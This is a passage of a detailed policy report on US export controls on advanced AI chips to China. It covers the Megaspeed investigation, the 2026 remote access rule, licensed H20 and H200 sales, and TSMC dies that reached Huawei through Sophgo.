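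BIS took a year to answer. On 31 May 2026 it published guidance that the requirement still applied because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). Rosenbaum and Levitt add that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had ruled on 12 May that the press release was a rule and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress. The ruling could not force BIS to enforce anything, but it added to the confusion. An exporter who sold to a Chinese subsidiary during that year could argue that the law was unclear, which would make a prosecution harder.

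China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls. Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that trade lawyers saw the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction. A large exception let "bona fide" data-centre operators, a term BIS did not define, continue using and servicing their existing chips until further notice. The guidance also did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips owned by others. Liu reports that Chinese technology companies had already turned to data centres in South-East Asia for the computing power to train their next models.

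### Megaspeed's imports, customers and owners

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, became the best-known supplier of this kind. It separated from 7Road, a Chinese video-game company, in 2023. C4ADS (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. It rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in the region, including in Malaysia.

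That rental business was generally lawful as long as the chips stayed outside China and Megaspeed was not itself a Chinese company under the 2023 rule, but there are doubts about both conditions.

The doubt about location arises because Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites did not include roughly 50,000 of the imported chips. If the $4.6 billion paid for all 136,000 chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported, they cost about $34,000 each on average, and the uncounted chips would be worth about $1.7 billion.

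Innocent explanations could account for at least part of the gap. Import records can count a server twice if it enters Singapore and later Malaysia. Some chips may have been in storage when Nvidia made its count, and Megaspeed may have resold others to companies in the region, as such sales usually needed no licence. Investigators could test these explanations by comparing the serial numbers in Nvidia's sales records with those of working machines at the sites.

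Megaspeed's ownership matters because of the 2023 rule on Chinese subsidiaries. C4ADS found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, but such ties are not enough to establish whether the rule applies. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were a company headquartered in China, every advanced chip sold to Megaspeed after November 2023 would have needed a licence, even if the chip never left Malaysia. The rule might not apply if the owners were private individuals in China with no Chinese parent company above Megaspeed.

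### The investigations

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Singapore began its own in February 2025, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). Singapore's inquiry concerns possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country on their way to Malaysia. Making a false declaration is an offence under Singapore's law, so its courts could convict someone without deciding whether anyone broke American export controls.

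In May 2025 American investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce Department agents and Singapore police inspected the company's sites and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Huang left on 30 August 2025.

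Cooperation between the two governments seems to have been poor. Singapore asked US authorities for help in September 2025 and later complained that it had received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Without American sales records, Singapore would find it hard to prove where servers went, and the United States can't easily inspect sites in Singapore without local help.

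The case became front-page news in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. He returned less than two weeks later. The ties make it fair to ask how carefully Nvidia examined a large customer, but they are not evidence of where any chip went.

On 16 November the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) published a joint statement on the investigation. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) points out that the statement announced no charges and did not specify the number of chips or the sum of money involved. A week later BIS put Megaspeed and six related firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that diversion had occurred.

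The listing is broader than Nvidia's ban. Any seller now needs a licence to supply Megaspeed with anything covered by US export law, including spare parts and ordinary servers, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. But the listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and in the meantime other sellers could legally supply the company unless they knew that the destination, use or owner was forbidden. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the American and Singaporean investigations continue.

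Megaspeed appears in the December 2026 indictment in the Supermicro case but is not a defendant. No court has found that Megaspeed smuggled chips, that the missing 50,000 are in China, or that a Chinese company controls it.

### The dispute between Treasury and Commerce

The delay in listing Megaspeed caused a public quarrel inside the US government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted to blacklist the company "for months" and that the Defense and State departments agreed (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). He blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department, which he said "has the pen".

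A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides by majority vote which companies to add to the Entity List, so three departments could in theory have outvoted Commerce. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, which gives it considerable control over timing. ABC News reports that President Trump suggested Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the delay had more to do with diplomacy than with weak evidence. The suspension of the affiliates rule in 2025 was also part of a trade deal with China.

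A more serious accusation is that Nvidia influenced the investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times account based on unnamed officials. Nvidia's general counsel reportedly emailed investigators in August 2025, claiming to have permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The investigators declined a meeting, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Regulators often stand aside for a criminal investigation, so the order of events does not show that the lawyer caused the pause.

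### Chinese-owned companies in the United States

A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips, and that some had then leased or sold them to companies in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

The purchases may have been legal. A sale inside the United States is not an export, so the 2023 requirement does not apply to it, whoever owns the buyer. If the buyer keeps the chips in an American data centre and leases them out over a network, no chip crosses a border. Shipping them to Malaysia is an export, but before 19 November 2026 this generally needed a licence only if the recipient had a Chinese parent or the sender knew of a forbidden use. A Chinese-owned firm in California could therefore buy chips that its parent could not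 import, and could often lawfully resell them abroad.

### The remote access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

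The rule regulates the rental of chips by regulating their supply to data centres. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A licence is also required if a data centre's customers later change in a way that meets this test. For example, if a Malaysian data centre imports chips for local customers and then starts renting large numbers of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case.

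Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must check who their customers are, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. These checks are wider than the licence requirement for rentals, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Renting to a customer with a Chinese shareholder therefore calls for closer examination but does not automatically require a licence.

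The threshold for "significant", about 760 H100s or about 215 of Nvidia's newer B300s, applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. At 40% of their peak speed, 757 H100s could train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in about seven and a half months. A Chinese laboratory that stays below the threshold can therefore do useful research and train medium-sized models, but would find the largest training runs very difficult.

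The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a website shows each user. BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exemption spares ordinary online businesses, but the chips used for recommender systems can also train a language model.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not a Chinese customer is involved. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State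 or the national security adviser.

### Evasion and enforcement

A Chinese laboratory could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres. The 7,000 chips could answer users' questions or run many small experiments. They would be poorly suited to training one large model, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly and delays between sites would slow it down. If the operators built fast links between the sites, the sites would probably count as one group under the rule.

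Hiding the customer would be more effective. A Chinese company could rent through a reseller in Japan or a new firm in Dubai with no visible Chinese parent. The rule covers indirect access only if the exporter knows about it, and a careful front company leaves little for the exporter to find. (In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberately not asking is no defence.) A company with a large recommender business could also rent chips for that business and use some of them to train other models. Providers can see how many chips a customer uses and when, but usually not what the customer is computing.

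The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it appears not to cover chips that have never left the United States. A Chinese company could therefore still rent chips in a Virginia data centre. Lawler's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export control law to remote access, which could let BIS regulate these rentals too. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it has not become law.

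Legislation could also reduce the scope for lawsuits. BIS made assertions about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Operators who relied on the old understanding that rental was generally legal have good reason to challenge any penalties for it.

The main enforcement tool is the threat of cutting off future supplies. Data centres that already rented large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue or face future export restrictions. This threat is serious for an operator that needs a new generation of Nvidia chips every year or two, but much less so for one that has all the chips it wants. BIS also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing, which gives their governments a reason to inspect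 data centres themselves. Those inspections could matter more than anything BIS does directly, because it has so few officers in the region.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

There is no reliable public total for Chinese rentals abroad. BIS did not give one with its rule, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes, so it is hard to predict how much the rule will reduce China's access.

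Megaspeed gives a rough idea of how much computing power Chinese customers might rent abroad. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia counted at its sites would amount to 86,000 H100e if they were on average as fast as an H100, or about 190,000 if they were the same mix of models that Epoch assumed for the missing chips. Epoch's figures imply that China itself had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the chips at Megaspeed's sites would equal 4% to 10% of the domestic stock. These figures are an upper limit on what Megaspeed could rent to Chinese customers from those sites, because some of the chips may serve other customers or stand idle. Chips rented from other providers would add to the total.

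Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to at least double if it loses all its overseas computing power. If the time needed were inversely proportional to computing power, at least half of Moonshot's computing power would be abroad. This inference is shaky, because releases also depend on data and staff, and Moonshot may not be typical. But it suggests that rented chips provide a large share of some leading laboratories' computing power.

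### Should the United States allow rental?

The best argument for allowing rental is that the chips stay out of China. An operator can identify its customer, report unusual use and cut off access within minutes. None of this is possible once a smuggled server reaches Shenzhen. The PLA would also be unwise to process secrets in a foreign data centre that American or Malaysian officials could inspect, and it can rent chips more safely from companies inside China, as it already does. Rental also brings revenue to American companies and may take customers from Huawei.

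But cutting off a customer's access does not undo the training it has already done. A laboratory can download a finished 100-gigabyte model in under 15 minutes over a one-gigabit connection, then run it in China or publish it for anyone to use, including the PLA. Monitoring is therefore much more useful against a customer who needs the chips every day, such as a company serving millions of users, than against a laboratory that needs them for a single three-month training run.

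Rental with good checks can be acceptable if the main aim is to keep hardware from the Chinese military. But if the aim is to limit China's total computing power, a chip in Malaysia that a Beijing laboratory uses full-time is nearly as bad as one in Beijing. BIS now takes the second view for large training runs, although it can approve some rentals with conditions after case-by-case review.

If a ban cut off their rented chips, some Chinese laboratories might turn to smugglers, as some Chinese buyers seem to have done when Washington blocked the H20 in 2025. Others might buy from Huawei if it has chips to spare. But smuggling enough servers to replace a large rented cluster would be slow and expensive, so a ban would probably still reduce the computing power available to Chinese laboratories for at least a year or two.

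## Chips sold to China legally, from the A800 to the H200

Chinese companies have also bought Nvidia chips legally. Epoch AI's figures imply that they imported about 1.5 million H20 chips before April 2025, roughly three times the number of chips Epoch thinks smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025. But the H20 is much slower at arithmetic, so the imported H20s had only a third of the smuggled chips' combined computing power.

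Four chip models account for most legal sales to China since the controls began, and Nvidia designed three of them to fall just under a US export limit.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Legal sale to China | Number sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 624 | about 2,000 | 400 | November 2022 to October 2023 | Unknown |
| H800 | 1,979 | 3,350 | 400 | Early 2023 to October 2023 | Unknown |
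| H20 | 296 | 4,000 | 900 | Early 2024 to April 2025; with a licence since July 2025 | About 1.5 million before April 2025 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4,800 | 900 | With a licence since December 2025 | Perhaps 90,000 by late October 2026 |

The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both a TPP of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. The A100's links ran at exactly 600 and the H100's at 900. Nvidia cut both to 400 without changing the chips' arithmetic speed, and sold the modified versions as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

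In October 2023 BIS replaced its limit on link speed with a limit on arithmetic speed, so Nvidia switched to reducing arithmetic speed. The H20 has the same link speed as an H100 and more memory bandwidth, but 85% less arithmetic speed.

Nvidia sold the H200 worldwide from 2024 and did not design it specially for China. In January 2026 BIS set new limits that allowed its sale to China: a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's TPP of 15,832 is well below the limit, while AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, only just qualifies.

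### Why the H20 suits running models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, and runs on a single H20. The two steps take very different times:

- Reading: 70 gigabytes ÷ 4,000 gigabytes per second = 17.5 milliseconds
- Arithmetic: 140 billion operations (two per parameter) ÷ 296 trillion per second ≈ 0.5 milliseconds

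When generating text, the H20 spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory. It can produce about 57 tokens a second, compared with about 48 for an H100, which is 6.7 times as fast at arithmetic but has less memory bandwidth.

The H100 does better when many people use the model at once. A chip can read the parameters once and use them to produce a token for each of many conversations, so additional users add arithmetic without adding parameter reads. On these figures, an H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous conversations and an H100 at about 295. In practice, a chip also has to read stored results for every conversation, which favours the H20's faster memory.

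During training, a chip applies the parameters to thousands of tokens each time it reads them from memory, so training speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. A training run that would take 5,000 H100s about five weeks would take 5,000 H20s about 33 weeks.

The H20 is generally better suited to running models than to training them, but there are exceptions. It is slow to start answering a long prompt because reading the prompt takes a lot of arithmetic. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes many answers and learns from the best, consists largely of generating text, which the H20 does well. The 2023 limit hardly restricted a military unit that only wanted to run a finished model.

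### The reversals of 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July officials said they would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

By then Beijing itself was discouraging purchases. Its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about back doors, and officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have increased this opposition by saying that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had found his remarks insulting. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter to October,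 although American licences were available for most of the later quarter.

In December 2025, President Trump announced he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% payment to the government. The H200's TPP is more than three times the level at which BIS first restricted chips in 2022.

### The rule of 15 January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote this decision into its regulations five weeks later. Under the new rule, officials review applications for chips below the two limits case by case if the exporter submits a set of certifications. Applications without them still face a presumption of denial.

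The easier review covers only exports from the United States. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they have to pass through America on their way to China. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test every shipment there, although it may test a sample of the chips and not each one. The detour also lets the government collect its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the country. (The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.)

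The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans. Sales of a chip to China also may not exceed half of that chip's total sales for use in the United States since its launch. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this cap would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. The cap also ends the practice of designing chips only for China, because such a chip would have no American sales and so a cap of zero.

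The buyer cannot be a military or military-intelligence user or a company on the Entity List, and cannot give such users remote access. It must describe its physical security and how it checks its customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of the buyer's intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

Under a further condition, companies that rent out computing power and their cloud customers may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, from publishing a new Qwen model trained on its licensed H200s. No other part of the rule addresses the PLA's easiest way to benefit from American computing power, which is to download a finished model. But BIS would find it hard to prove which chips a Chinese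 company had used for training.

The rule also treats Chinese companies' foreign data centres more strictly than their domestic ones. Applications to send H200s to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial, even though American officials could inspect the chips much more easily there than in Shanghai.

### Licences, stock and deliveries

Licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under export control law to publish the applications for Nvidia's and AMD's chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and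 AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

BIS granted these licences between December 2025 and May 2026, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

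Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and built about 250,000 more by early March 2026, according to the Institute for Progress. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million by January. But Beijing had not approved the imports, so Nvidia stopped production in March and moved the capacity to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, which was in strong demand in America. Later that month Huang said production for China would restart.

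Very few H200s were shipped to China before the summer. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) noted that Nvidia was still leaving China's data centres out of its sales forecast.

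Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the reported price of $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s, or a tenth of the number BIS had licensed.

Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion. That is far more than Nvidia's sales, so either Nvidia and its partners still owned most of them or the reported number of chips is too high.

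On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason.

### Washington or Beijing?

Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. The figure covers only legal sales of new chips. Chinese companies were still using older, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, and the share was no longer exactly zero once the August deliveries began.

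American policy caused most of the early decline. The October 2023 rule ended sales of the A800 and H800, and the April 2025 licence requirement stopped sales of the H20 when they were running at more than $1 billion a month.

Since the summer of 2025, Beijing has probably been a greater obstacle to these sales than Washington. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that every H200 purchase needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The agency allowed small batches into the mainland and told companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. According to the Financial Times, the purpose was to help Chinese chipmakers by leaving them the mainland market.

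A company in Shenzhen could still use chips in Hong Kong over a network, but Tom's Hardware reports that Hong Kong can't power them. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would need 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

BIS had approved about 880,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies sought. Some of the applications for the other 2.5 million may have been speculative or still under review. About 790,000 of the approved chips went unsold, mostly because of Beijing. Deliveries would probably have been much the same if BIS had approved all 3.4 million, because Beijing was already keeping out chips that had licences.

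The cause of the November halt is less clear. Beijing was still holding back imports, but Nvidia had also just lost Huang over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and BIS had issued its remote access rule the day before Kress spoke. Nvidia announced a new board committee on national security and export controls on the same day, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026). American politics could now prevent sales even if Beijing allows imports. The Senate Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

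### Revenue, software and smuggling

Supporters of legal sales say that they earn money for American companies, but in 2026 this mattered little to Nvidia. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October, so the $2.4 billion from China was about 2% of the total. The government's 25% share would have been at most about $600 million. The argument was stronger in 2025, when Nvidia had a product it could sell only in China and had to write off billions of dollars when the rules changed. It also applies to some extent to the H200s already in stock, which few customers elsewhere were buying.

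The second argument is that chip sales keep China dependent on Nvidia's software, because Chinese programmers who use CUDA every day improve it and have less reason to learn Huawei's tools. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Whether lost Nvidia sales have helped Huawei depends on how many chips it can make. But the orders for more than two million H200s are good evidence that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips after three years of controls.

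The argument only works if China cooperates. Beijing understood that Washington wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent, and limited purchases for that reason. It could also have accepted H200s while Chinese chips were scarce and shut them out later. The sales would then have strengthened Chinese AI laboratories without creating lasting dependence. Allowing each large company ten thousand chips looks like a policy of this kind.

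Legal sales might also reduce smuggling, as they seem to have done when Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025. Too few licensed H200s have arrived to test this properly. Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October 2026 for roughly $62,000 each, more than twice the reported price of a licensed one, so the black market clearly still existed. But the university is on the Entity List and can't buy licensed chips, and legal H200s wouldn't satisfy buyers who want Nvidia's newer B200 or B300. Legal sales could at best reduce smuggling by ordinary companies that are content with an older chip.

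### Computing power and military users

The simplest objection is that the chips add to China's computing power. The Institute for Progress calculated that a million of them would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could produce in 2026. The 880,000 licensed chips would have increased China's total computing power by about 44% from Epoch's figures for the end of 2025, while the 89,000 or so that Nvidia appears to have sold increased it by about 4%. Most of the feared increase didn't happen, but only because Beijing refused the chips. BIS had approved almost as many as its cap seems to allow.

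Critics also doubt that any promise of civilian use can be enforced. The Commerce Department approved chip sales to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which appear on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The January rule does not exclude companies on that list, which is separate from the Entity List and BIS's definition of a military user. The Pentagon added some of the buyers only after they had received their licences. Being on the list doesn't prove that a company supplies the PLA, because the Pentagon also includes companies that it thinks contribute to military-civil fusion more generally.

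There is no public evidence that a licensed H200 has reached a military user. This is weak reassurance, since the first sizeable deliveries were in August 2026 and BIS would have trouble detecting a violation. The licence conditions would probably stop Tencent from openly renting H200s to a PLA unit. They would do much less to stop a research institute from renting through a private company, and the PLA's suppliers already use such companies to buy chips.

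### Do sales to China take chips from American buyers?

The Institute for Progress considered chips already in stock separately from new production, and found only weak evidence that selling the stock would leave American customers short. Worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 had dropped from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025, as buyers moved to newer models.

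New production is different, because the H200 competes with better chips for scarce parts. It uses six stacks of the same type of high-bandwidth memory of which the B200 uses eight. If the supply of this memory is fixed, the memory for 100,000 H200s could have gone into 75,000 B200s, each of which is about 2.27 times as fast as an H200:

75,000 × 2.27 ≈ 170,000

The United States would therefore lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. By the same calculation, Nvidia could have built up to 187,500 B200s for American buyers instead of the 250,000 H200s it built in early 2026.

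That is close to a worst case. It assumes that memory makers could not produce any more, that memory was the scarcest part and that Nvidia would have used all of it for B200s. Vera Rubin uses a newer type of memory, so stopping H200 production frees some shared factory capacity but not parts that Vera Rubin can use. Still, Nvidia decided in March to move capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin, which shows that the two chips were competing for capacity and that Nvidia preferred its American customers once Beijing delayed.

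The delay left hundreds of thousands of finished chips that neither country was using. In late 2025, renting an H200 in the cloud typically cost about $4 an hour, or $35,000 for a full year, more than the $27,000 that Chinese buyers were paying for the chip itself. Some American companies would therefore probably have bought H200s at the Chinese price, but many were short of electricity and data-centre space and preferred to fill what they had with newer chips that do more work per watt. The January rule requires exporters to provide data showing that American orders won't be delayed, but it doesn't mention prices. The Institute for Progress recommends that BIS also ask applicants for their current American orders and prices. These are private, so outsiders can't confirm whether American companies would have bought the chips at the Chinese price.

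## Foreign-made parts in Huawei's Ascend chips

Beijing kept most licensed H200s out of the mainland to leave that market to Chinese chipmakers, of which Huawei is the largest. Huawei built its 2024 and 2025 Ascend chips largely from logic dies made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea, so its output in those years is not proof that China no longer needs foreign suppliers. Huawei got the dies in breach of US export controls.

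### How Huawei lost its manufacturer

Huawei announced its first two Ascend chips in October 2018. The 310 was a small chip for cameras and other devices, and the 910, which went on sale in August 2019, was for data centres. On paper the 910 performed 256 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about twice as many as Nvidia's V100, the leading AI chip of the time. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, or foundry, made its logic die on a 7-nanometre process. (The number is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and a lower number means denser transistors.)

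Huawei's Entity Listing in May 2019 did little to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, because the chips were foreign goods with little American content. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed, and in August to any chips meant for Huawei, whoever designed them. TSMC had about four months to finish orders already in production. TSMC says in its 2024 annual report that it has shipped nothing to Huawei since September 2020.

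Huawei then turned to SMIC to make its next data-centre chip, the 910B. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that SMIC struggled to get production going. While SMIC was learning to make the dies, Huawei got millions of them from TSMC.

### The Sophgo order

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, examined a 910B from a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. The logic die had come from TSMC. A Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025) says it matched a die that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and BIS put the company on the Entity List in January 2025.

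Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research institute, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million of these dies and that they probably ended up with Huawei. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. In a 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on China dated the shipments to 2023 and 2024 and, citing SemiAnalysis, valued the wafers at roughly $500 million.

These figures are consistent. At about $10,000 a wafer, a common estimate for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, $500 million buys about 50,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, the size Epoch AI gives for the dies in the later 910C. To get 2.9 million good dies, TSMC would have needed a yield (the share of dies that work) of a little over 70%, which is plausible for a mature process.

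The 910C joins two of these dies in one package and is worth roughly 0.8 H100e on paper. If every die had ended up in a working 910C, the Sophgo order would have given China about 1.1 million H100e. Epoch's central estimate for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000. Ascend chips do less useful work than Nvidia chips with the same arithmetic speed, but the Sophgo order may still have weakened the controls more than all known server smuggling.

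### Why TSMC could miss it

TSMC says it told the American and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company, and says it has cooperated with them since. It also says its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of who uses the final product.

A chip designer sends the foundry a file containing the shapes to print on each layer of the chip. The foundry checks that its machines can print them reliably, but doesn't normally work out what the circuit does. The chip's final speed also depends on its clock rate and on how another company packages it. The foundry therefore relies largely on the designer's description of the chip.

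Sophgo was also a believable customer. It sold its own AI chips and had ties to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. Until November 2023, a Chinese designer could lawfully order a fast AI die if the die's connections to other chips were slow enough and it wasn't for Huawei.

Heim nonetheless argues that TSMC should have refused. The design was recognisably for AI, the customer was Chinese, and there was an obvious risk that the dies would go to a company like Huawei. TSMC should also have questioned an order for 2.9 million large AI dies from a little-known designer. By comparison, Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025. Because TSMC had made Huawei's original Ascend chips, it could in principle have compared the designs.

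### The penalty

US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, which on $500 million would be $1 billion. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay that much or more. In its letter of 6 August 2026, the Select Committee still described the penalty as "potential".

Earlier settlements suggest a smaller sum. In 2023 Seagate paid $300 million for selling Huawei $1.1 billion of hard drives, or 27% of their value. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026) reports that the German company agreed to pay 50% of the value of its sales to Huawei. At those rates TSMC would owe between $135 million and $250 million. Even $1 billion would be only about 1% of its 2024 revenue. Losing access to American chipmaking tools would hurt TSMC far more, but Washington could hardly impose that penalty without also cutting off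 Nvidia's chip supply.

### New checks on foundries

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipments to China of chips that could be used for AI and were made on a 7-nanometre or more advanced process. The January 2025 foundry rule presumes that a logic chip made on a 16-nanometre, 14-nanometre or more advanced process is a controlled AI chip.

The rule would have made the Sophgo order much harder to place. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also makes on a 7-nanometre process, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. A 665-square-millimetre die of the same density would have around 44 billion, so nobody could truthfully have certified that the chip had fewer than 30 billion.

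In a separate report, the House Select Committee on China points out that a Chinese designer can still order a chip faster than US rules allow by keeping it under 30 billion transistors, or by leaving out HBM and staying under a different limit. At the A100's density, 30 billion transistors fit on about 460 square millimetres, more than half the area of the largest die that today's machines can print.

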